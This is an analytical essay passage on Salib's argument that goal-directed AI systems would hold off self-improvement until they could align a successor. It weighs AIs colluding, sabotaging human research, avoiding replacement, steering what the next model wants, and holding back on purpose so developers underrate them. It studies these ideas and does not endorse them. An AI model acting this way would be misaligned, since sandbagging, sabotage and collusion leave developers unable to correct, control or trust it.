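Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that an improved system keeps its goals (aligning it). If it could align a successor early on, it could improve itself without fear. Salib thinks recognising the danger will come first, because ordinary people can follow the argument but very few can advance machine learning. He expects alignment to come last, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He concludes that an AI of roughly human ability would not improve itself until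 it had solved alignment, and predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if AIs can decide the matter.

Companies might push ahead regardless, as they do now despite their own warnings. Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate better than rival companies, because there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. The systems might also sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable models.

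The argument assumes that AI systems have lasting goals of their own and act on them against their developers' wishes. A system that only carries out the research its developers assign has no such reason to refuse. Salib accepts that people could improve AI using systems unaware of their own goals, but he doesn't count this as self-improvement. Using them this way would still be successor design, and it is closer to how companies use their models now.

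Even a system with goals of its own might accept the risk that its successor won't share them. Suppose that it can achieve 10 units of what it wants by itself, while a successor could achieve 100 but has only a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If a successor with different goals would achieve nothing the system values, building one still brings 30 units on average. Refusing may not protect the system either, since its developers will probably build a better model without it and stop running the old one. Salib mentions this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but a system that couldn't obstruct it would do better to help and try to influence what the next model wants.

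By November 2026 there was no sign of the plateau, and METR had found the opposite at Anthropic. This shows that any incentives the models have had so far haven't stopped them from speeding up the work. It doesn't refute Salib, because people still decided which models to build.

Salib's argument is about motive, not ability. He says that self-improvement need not be impossible or even difficult, so his argument doesn't support inferring from human failure that AI systems can't do it. But it does make their failures harder to interpret, because if a capable system held back on purpose, its developers would see only poor research and might conclude that it could do no better.
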